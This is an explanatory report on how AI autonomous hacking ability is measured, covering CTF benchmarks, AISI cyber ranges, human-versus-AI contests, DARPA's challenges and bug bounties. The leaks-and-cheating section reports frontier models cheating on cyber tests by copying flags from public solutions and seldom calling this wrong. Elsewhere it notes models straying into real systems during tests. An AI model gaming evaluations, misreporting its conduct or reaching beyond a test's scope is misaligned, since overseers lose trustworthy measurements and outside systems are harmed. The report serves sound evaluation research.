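# AI and Autonomous Cyber Intrusion: Measured Progress from Hacking Challenges to Hardened Networks

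## What autonomous intrusion means and how it is measured

In late 2023, the best AI models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

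Autonomous intrusion means an AI system breaking into a computer network and reaching a set goal there, with no human choosing or carrying out the steps. AISI's result fits that definition, but nobody was defending the simulated network, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. How far the result applies to a real company depends on what an intrusion involves and which parts of it the test covered.

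### An intrusion from start to finish

Marlow Pumps is an invented company with 300 employees that makes pumps for water utilities. Someone wants the drawings for its next model, which are stored on a server that only a dozen engineers in the design office can access.

The intruder begins with reconnaissance, learning which of Marlow's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they use, and who works there. Much of this information is public. The intruder then gains initial access, the first foothold inside the network, perhaps through a flaw in an internet-facing machine or a stolen password. Suppose the intruder now controls a laptop in the accounts department.

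The laptop alone doesn't give the intruder access to the drawings, because the clerk who uses it cannot open them. So the intruder tries to raise their privileges from an ordinary user's to an administrator's, and to move from the laptop to other machines, which security people call lateral movement. The intruder usually alternates between the two, using added privileges on one machine to reach another, until they get to the design server and copy the drawings. A criminal gang might instead lock every file and demand a ransom.

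An intruder has to try to stay unnoticed at every stage. If someone in Marlow's IT department notices a laptop in accounts contacting the design office at three in the morning, they can cut it off, and the intruder may have to start again. The intruder benefits when defenders are slow to notice. A leaflet from Highland Council in Scotland, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, divides an attack into survey, delivery, breach and affect, and warns that attackers are much harder to detect once they have full access.

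Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses, follow much the same sequence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), described an exercise in which its red team gained lasting access to an organisation's network, moved across several geographically separate sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones. CISA also uses such exercises to measure dwell time, the period an intruder could spend inside a network.

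The attack on Marlow is targeted. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, treats un-targeted attacks separately in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). An un-targeted attacker has no particular interest in Marlow and will break into any vulnerable company. A model that can only beat weak networks is already useful to such an attacker.

### The vocabulary

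A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not permit. When a software maker learns of one, it can issue a patch that removes the flaw, which customers then have to install. Many publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Marlow could install every patch on the day it came out and still be open to a zero-day.

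An exploit is working code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine.

A language model only produces text, so to break into a system it needs an agent scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce the next command. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. A token budget caps how many tokens a model may use on one attempt, which in effect limits how long it can work.

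The scaffold and the token budget both make a large difference to scores. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the Anthropic model was still making progress on simulated networks when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A published score therefore measures a model with a particular scaffold and budget, and a low score may only mean that the testers stopped early.

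### Four abilities that headlines run together

A headline about AI hacking may mean that a model found a flaw, exploited one, chained many steps together across a network, or did all of this against a hardened target while active defenders tried to stop it. A hardened target is patched, tightly configured, and built to good security practice. Active defenders are people or automated systems that respond to an attack in progress.

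The research group Epoch AI stresses in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness, such as a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out how to corrupt that memory precisely enough to make the machine do what the attacker wants. Some flaws never allow this. ExploitGym is a test built on 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators told Epoch AI they thought only 60–70% of those vulnerabilities could let an attacker run code of their choosing, even with standard protections turned off.

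Finding flaws also helps defenders at least as directly as attackers, since a maker can patch a flaw even if no one has written an exploit for it. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed out that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

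Chaining steps together is harder than carrying out a single exploit because each added step is another chance to fail. AISI notes that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks need dozens of steps across many machines. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If the model can try each step twice, its chance of passing a step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing to about 92%. Real steps are neither equally difficult nor independent, so these figures don't describe any actual model. They do suggest that a model gets through a long attack by noticing when something has failed and trying again, which a larger token budget helps it do.

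Active defenders make it risky for an attacker to retry. In AISI's spring 2026 simulations, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could fail noisily as often as its budget allowed. At Marlow, the third noisy failure might end the attack. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, measured evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on its short tests of network attack and of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evasion, about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network. The two testers built different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed threshold, so any claim about hardened targets needs to specify the defences.

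A network can also have hardening without active defence, or the reverse. CISA's human red team attacked two US critical-infrastructure organisations at the same time and published the results in August 2026. One security team isolated the affected machines within minutes, according to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*; the other organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards. Because the faster team had stopped the first intrusion, CISA continued the test there on the assumption that an attacker was already inside. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the red team then took full control of that network too, through weaknesses in how the organisation managed accounts and identities. That organisation had good defenders but serious gaps in its network,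 whereas AISI's Zero Energy was a hardened network with no one monitoring it.

### Autonomy, capability and uplift

An intrusion is autonomous to the extent that the model, rather than a person, chooses the steps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models in Zero Energy only an objective, and they worked out the steps themselves. That is a high degree of autonomy, although people still picked the target and told the models to attack it. This kind of test does not address whether a model would ever be motivated to break into something unasked.

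Capability is what a system can do, with or without human help. A thermostat is completely autonomous but can do almost nothing. A model that needs a human to suggest its next move every hour may get into networks that no unaided model could. Zorz notes that AISI expects a human steering the agent could improve its results.

Uplift is how much a human attacker gains from having the model, and measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. In biology studies of this kind, AISI found that non-experts using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The Zero Energy tests included no such comparison. Uplift also varies with the person. A model as capable as a competent professional would transform what a beginner can do but might save an expert only a few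 days.

Recent attacks in Britain show why the three need separate names. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. The attackers still gained speed, scale and persistence, at lower cost. They therefore had uplift, and handed at least some of the work to agents, without any new capability.

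### What each kind of evidence can show

Self-contained challenges give the clearest measurements. The usual form is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the solver recovers a hidden piece of text called a flag, so a computer can mark the answer. Testers can give every new model the same puzzles several times and compare success rates across years. However, each puzzle isolates a skill and has no defenders. Success rates also stop being informative once models get close to the maximum score, which Epoch AI points out can be well below 100% when some questions are faulty.

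Competitions add a time limit, a common set of rules and sometimes human opponents. New problems also make it less likely that a model saw the answers during training. But a ranking depends on who entered, and when organisers plant the flaws themselves, they decide how hard those flaws are to find.

That objection doesn't apply to flaws in real software, because nobody planted them and the software's maintainers can confirm they are real. The total number of flaws found is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations rose sharply in the spring of 2026, just as some of those organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of usage credits into the search, and that earlier models might have found the same flaws for the same money.

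The main way to test chaining under controlled conditions is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a whole attack can run from start to finish. Its builders decide what it contains. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak path, so a model that solved one had found a path known to exist. Zero Energy had no planted path, though a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz notes that it also had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that pile up in most companies. The lack of a security team probably makes a range easier to attack than a real network, but the lack of old systems and careless employees may well make it harder.

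Live networks have all of these things, but tests on them are not repeatable because each network is different and testers must avoid damaging it. CISA's two organisations faced the same red team at the same time and responded in opposite ways, so a single success or failure on one company's network is weak evidence about another's.

Incident reports record what attackers, or models that strayed out of a test, did to real victims. They can establish that something has happened, but they are poor evidence of what AI cannot do, since attackers have no reason to use a difficult method where an easy one works. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases don't show how the models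 would have fared against a network with no exposed credentials. Incident reports also omit intrusions that nobody noticed or disclosed.

Fitting a trend to scattered test results gives a rate of progress. The usual measure is the cyber time horizon, which is the length of hacking task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes with a stated chance of success, often 50%. A trend has the same limits as the tasks behind it, so a forecast based on tasks without defenders doesn't account for defenders. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models then exceeded both trends.

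Expert judgement can cover things that no test does, such as what criminals want and what they can afford. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the NCSC's assessors draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. Because some of this evidence is classified, outsiders cannot check all of the assessors' reasoning. NCSC assessments use a fixed scale on which each probability phrase stands for a set range. In one assessment, the assessors judge that AI will "almost certainly" make "elements of" intrusion operations more effective and efficient. This confident judgement is about parts of an attack and does not extend to an AI system carrying out a whole attack alone.

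## Self-contained hacking challenges

Every year, universities, companies and hacking clubs write new capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges for people to solve in competitions. AI researchers collect old challenges into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they can give to different models.

### How a benchmark works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code) and exploiting flawed programs, plus a miscellaneous category.

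In one task, the agent must log in to a small website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent receives a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag is behind the login page on a separate server running the same site. The source code contains a working username and password, and a bug in how the site checks the one-time codes lets a visitor skip them. An agent that exploits both weaknesses can log in and read the flag.

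A program compares the agent's answer with the correct flag and awards 1 or 0. This score doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the password. In one run on the login task, GPT-4o failed the question about where the second weakness was but still produced the flag.

They measured each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An ordinary competitor would usually need longer than that team. AISI rates its own tasks by the years of experience they require and also gives each a completion time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

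Testers also have to decide how many attempts a model gets. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 easy tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Counting any success is reasonable because an attacker can often try again too, but a score from ten attempts isn't directly comparable to a score from one.

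### The rise in scores since 2023

*InterCode* (2023) introduced 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of the 81 it tried, and in September the agent EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100. By December Turtayev and colleagues had solved 81 of the 85 challenges they considered usable, or 95%, with up to five attempts at each.

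Much of that rise came from better scaffolds, the software around the model. With the benchmark's basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in up to ten attempts at each. When Turtayev and colleagues gave it more turns and tools, and had it plan and write out its reasoning before acting, it solved 79 in up to five attempts at each. The low scores of early 2024 were partly due to how little work testers had put into scaffolds.

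University-level puzzles remained difficult for longer. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) collected 200 of them from New York University's annual competition. Shapira's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026) describes an April 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 118, or 59%, while GPT-5.2 solved 27. All ten models in that study used the same scaffold, which may have suited some better than others. Switching only the operating system, to one with more security tools installed, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 42.5% to 52%.

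On Cybench, the best models of 2024 could solve only tasks that human teams had first solved within 11 minutes. Shapira reports that by August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of all the tasks with one attempt and 97% with ten.

AISI's suite covers similar skills at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice (roughly one to three years' experience), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten). It had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. The success rate on apprentice tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in AISI's December 2025 report. No model completed an expert task before April 2025.

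A year later the best models were completing most of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's average success rates at expert level:

| Model | Expert-level success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is within the margin of error. The percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts, and going from always failing one task to always solving it would raise a model's score by almost five points. Earlier in April, AISI had scored Mythos Preview at 73%. Both models lead GPT-5.4 by a much larger margin. On practitioner-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 99%.

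Models that anyone can download were a few months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

GPT-6 Astra later solved 20 of Irregular's 22 self-contained challenges at least once. This result doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of GPT-5.5, because Irregular's challenges are different from AISI's and "at least once" is a more generous measure than an average. With only two challenges unsolved, the next model has very little room to improve on this set.

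### AI against human teams

Live contests use new puzzles, and AI agents' results in 2025 varied widely between contests. In March, the research group Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box set 20 challenges for AI agents and human teams. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams, though only 158 teams solved anything. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that CAI's builders had spent about 500 hours on it. The team behind another agent, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours and came 33rd. CAI also entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied contest, where it solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th.

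Anthropic tried Claude in harder events that April. It solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for the contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference. In June it entered an invitation-only contest for technology companies. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, then solved only two more in two days and finished 39th.

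Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that teams at the DEF CON final in August 2025 solved two challenges with major help from language models, but that the models weren't particularly useful on the others. In November, Hack The Box set 36 challenges for 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, and at 1.69 times their rate among the top 5%. But the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best team using AI solved 32.

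A few months later, entrants had largely automated the BSides San Francisco contest. Sixteen of 688 teams solved every challenge in 2026, while only the winner had come close in 2025. The top ten teams ran systems that did everything from noticing a new challenge to submitting its flag. Include Security's contestant, who had finished fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The winning team ran several models in parallel on each challenge and had another model pass useful discoveries between them.

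The organisers of these events could easily miss the change. For *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) asked the hosts of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The hosts replied that they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. The researchers then built an agent that solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes.

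The same researchers report that the top team at another event, Insomni'hack, used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. One of the remaining three was a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the last required players to trick the organisers in person. AI didn't solve these three mostly because an agent couldn't access them.

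BSides puzzles are easy to medium in difficulty. In April 2026, Include Security judged that AI still couldn't solve most challenges at the hardest contests on its own, though it had apparently solved the cryptography challenges at hxp, another elite contest, in December 2025. That judgement predates GPT-6 Astra by months, so it is weak evidence about what the best models of December 2026 could do at DEF CON.

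Human teams are also becoming a poor baseline for judging AI, because many strong teams now use it. In Hack The Box's main 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had a registered AI agent, though registered agents submitted only 4.2% of all flags. Help Net Security notes that the contest data don't show whether the agents helped those teams reach the top or good teams were simply the first to adopt them.

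### What novices gain

Most of the people building these contest systems already know a lot about hacking. RAND, a US research organisation, studied what AI could do for people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's randomised trial for AISI, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which they used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours to work through three chains of challenges, each amounting to a complete attack.

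Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the differences were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the chatbots were better at helping people start than at helping them finish. Safeguards refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

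In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole exercise cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

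No novices took part in that second study, so it didn't measure uplift directly. It infers that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same results. That seems broadly right, though a beginner might not know what to do about a hung process. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of a better way of using them, since a chatbot's user has to run each command and report what happened, while an agent does this itself. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

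Even so, the jump is too large for these details to explain. In the trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot nearly always failed the harder chains. A few months later, an agent finished them in less than an hour with almost no human input. Once an agent can do the whole task, how much it helps a beginner depends mainly on whether they can access it and whether it will carry out the request.

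### Leaks, cheating and full marks

Old challenges have published solutions, which a model may have memorised in training or may look up during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran the same agents on old challenges from the NYU benchmark and on new ones from five live contests. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. When the researchers gave one agent web search, its score on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases in which it used public solutions, and in 63 of those it copied the flag directly.

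Harder puzzles in the live contests may explain some of the gap between old and new puzzles. Lee and colleagues therefore also gave the old puzzles to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and told them to ignore any prior knowledge of the task. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, although the instruction could also have kept the models from using legitimate knowledge. The study shows that public benchmarks can mislead, but not by how much they do now, because those two models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the third in the main comparison, are all far weaker than the best models of 2026.

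Leaks can't account for the whole rise. The BSides puzzles were new in 2026, and automated systems solved most of them within minutes of release. Include Security points out, though, that easy puzzles are often small variations on published ones. AISI doesn't publish details of its high-risk tasks, which should make its scores less vulnerable to memorisation.

A success rate doesn't show which challenges a model solved legitimately, but *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that the record of each attempt can. AISI has used an automated monitor to search such records for cheating, which it defines as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4,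 GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The monitor can miss cases, so the reported rates are minimums.

The scoring program gives the same mark for a flag however the model got it. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks properly and gets 10 more flags by cheating, it scores 70%. Cheating may take skill, but a different skill from the one the task tests. It also makes models harder to compare, because some cheat more than others and AISI found no consistent link between cheating and capability. Asking a model what it did is little help, because models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

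AISI says that its staff read the records behind its published scores and that, as far as they know, the scores include no successful cheating. The expert-level figures from the spring therefore probably stand. Cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research non-profit METR. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also found agents cheating and built a tool to search its past records for other cases.

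A more basic problem is that the best models now fail few of the tasks. AISI's suite has only six tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and also the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could use. The suite cannot be used to tell whether a newer model is slightly or vastly better than these two, so scores near 100% may understate recent progress.

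### What a full score leaves unproved

Every CTF challenge has a solution, and benchmark builders check this. Zhang and colleagues included a working solution with each of their 40 tasks. An intruder at Marlow Pumps doesn't know whether a given machine has a usable flaw, and could spend a week on one that has none.

Even when a challenge is certain to contain a flaw, recognising it can be the hardest part. In a 2026 study that Shapira describes, the strongest agents solved 19 of 30 new web challenges. The planning component identified the right kind of flaw in 23 challenges, and the agents failed only four of those. In the other seven failures, it had not identified the right kind of flaw.

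Finding the flag also confirms that an agent has succeeded, whereas a professional tester has to judge whether they have found a real problem. For example, Include Security notes that data may seem exposed by mistake when the company meant it to be public. The tester may also have to search millions of lines of code, rather than the one small program in a typical CTF. They can also do serious damage by straying into a system that the client didn't agree to have tested.

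A full score also doesn't show how a model would do in a longer attack or against defenders. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that success on individual steps doesn't reliably predict success on a whole attack. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders, which will make the tests much more expensive to build and make their results depend on how good the defenders are.

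GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the choice of target can matter. The model solved 20 of Irregular's 22 self-contained challenges. On a set built on real software and hardware, with flaws that nobody had planted, it succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard and solved none in the top category.

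## Automated vulnerability-discovery competitions and bug bounties

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between fully autonomous computer systems. Seven teams had each built a system that had to find flaws in a set of programs, attack its rivals through those flaws and patch its own copies, all without human help. Language models were still years from being able to help with this work.

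### Why the 2016 systems did not carry over

DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) put the prize money at nearly $4 million. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won even though it crashed more than halfway through.

Mayhem used symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown, like x in algebra. Suppose a program fails only when the number you type, multiplied by 3 and increased by 7, equals 52. Guessing at random among four billion numbers could take a long time. Symbolic execution collects the conditions that lead to the failure and solves them, which gives 15 immediately. But every "if" in a program can double the number of paths to examine, so thirty independent ones give more than a billion paths.

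The contest kept this problem small by running simplified programs on DECREE, an operating system DARPA designed for the event. DECREE allowed programs only seven kinds of system request, compared with several hundred on Linux. Ordinary software also reads files, exchanges data with other programs and depends on code from many developers, and an analysis tool has to handle all of this. DARPA invited Mayhem to play against human teams at DEF CON that same week (DARPA, 2016), but Computerworld noted that nobody expected it to do well.

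### Real projects with planted flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects. The organisers planted flaws in them, mostly new ones that resembled past flaws, so that a model couldn't have memorised the answers.

For the final, each team got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and its system ran for about 143 hours. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. In some challenges the flaw could be anywhere in the project, while in others it was in a recent code change that the organisers provided. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one chosen part of the project.

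To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final based on its logs and the teams' code, describes the scoring. A proof earned up to 2 points and a correct patch up to 6. Judging whether someone else's bug report was genuine earned up to 1. A team could gain up to 7 more by correctly linking the proof, patch and report for the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. Slow or inaccurate submissions earned less.

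These rules reward saving a maintainer's time, so the ranking is a poor measure of how well each system could find flaws. Team 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner, but came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its own system. The 2016 systems also had to exploit the flaws they found, whereas AIxCC systems only had to trigger a crash.

### From the semifinal to the final

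The semifinal took place in August 2024 and the final in the summer of 2025. DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The figures below come from DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the award slides by the contest's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
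|---|---|---|
| Systems | nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, and some accounts still give the lower percentages based on that count. In its corrected announcement, DARPA also describes the 68% patch rate as a share of the flaws "identified", but the 43 patched flaws were 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those the teams found.

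The table pools every team's discoveries. The winning system, from Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities), found 43 flaws, so no single system came close to 86%. The jump in patching is also partly due to a rule change. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved the flaw, and the final dropped that condition.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is low because it counts any successful submission as a task, including a verdict on a bug report. The seven systems spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws they found, including patches. It excludes the cost of the two years the teams spent building the systems.

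Team Atlanta won $4 million with 393 points. Trail of Bits scored 219 and won $3 million, and Theori scored 211 and won $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause was Wireshark, a very large network analyser that filled about a terabyte of disk when a system compiled it. The last-placed system had submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw by the time its main computer ran out of memory.

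### How the winning system worked

*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Team Atlanta's system. When a new challenge arrived, the system compiled the project in several versions, located the harnesses and gave the challenge a share of the remaining budget. It then started several fuzzers.

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs. It starts with a few ordinary ones, alters them at random, runs the program on each, and keeps any that reach code no earlier input reached, which it then alters further. Checks compiled into the program stop it as soon as it does something like reading memory it shouldn't. ATLANTIS ran different fuzzers in parallel and shared useful inputs between them, because each did well on different programs.

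ATLANTIS also used program analysis to help its fuzzers. It used a form of symbolic execution, the technique behind Mayhem, to find inputs that met conditions random changes would rarely satisfy. It traced which functions called which others so it could steer the search towards suspicious code. In Java projects, it looked for routes from the input to security-sensitive operations.

The language models read code to work out what input format a harness expected, then wrote short programs that generated inputs in that format. They also picked out likely flaws and tried to write inputs that would trigger them. Failed attempts were sometimes still useful, because the fuzzers could further alter an input that nearly worked.

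ATLANTIS tested models' claims of flaws by rerunning each promising input in a copy of the organisers' environment and checking that the program failed. If the flaw was supposed to be in a recent change, it also checked that the older version did not fail. It compared crash records to remove duplicates. In the surviving logs, 118 of 1,003 candidate proofs passed verification.

The system sent each distinct proof to a set of patching agents, most of them built around language models that searched the code and proposed a fix. It then compiled the fix, retried the crashing input and ran the project's own tests before submitting it.

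### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing without a language model. They ran parallel fuzzers for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C projects but only 4 of the 23 in Java projects.

The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that this experiment missed. Fifteen of those were in challenges that came with a recent code change, which a model could read and reason about how to break. Others involved inputs that random alteration tends to ruin. For example, a program will usually reject a compressed file with one altered byte in the middle before running the flawed code. A model can instead write a script that creates the dangerous content and then compresses it. The models still struggled when an input needed several steps of encryption.

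The experiment ran under better conditions than the contest, and nobody tested a finalist's system without its language models. But the teams' spending supports the experiment's result. The 42-b3yond-6ug team relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and found almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta, though it spent $1,100 on language models in the final and Team Atlanta spent $29,400. In 2025, language models were a valuable addition to fuzzing, particularly for Java, but much of AIxCC's 86% was achievable without them.

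Patching depended much more on the models, and automatic checks were less reliable for patches. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Code patch the planted flaws, and experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic test. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Even the more careful finalists got 16–21% of their patches wrong.

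The best models of 2025 are now well behind, so these results are a minimum for what such a system could do in December 2026. DARPA followed the contest with $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who used their systems on important real software, where nobody had planted vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 by the time this ended in March 2026. However, DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with the software's maintainers, so people were involved in this stage.

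### XBOW on HackerOne

A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws in its products. These bug hunters usually have no access to the source code, and many other people have already searched the same products. In June 2025, an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US ranking of hunters on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounties.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 flaws, accepted another 303 as valid and had yet to decide on 158. Another 208 reports were duplicates, 209 were "informative" and 36 were "not applicable". Fixed and accepted flaws made up about 41% of the reports with a listed outcome. XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which these figures contradict.

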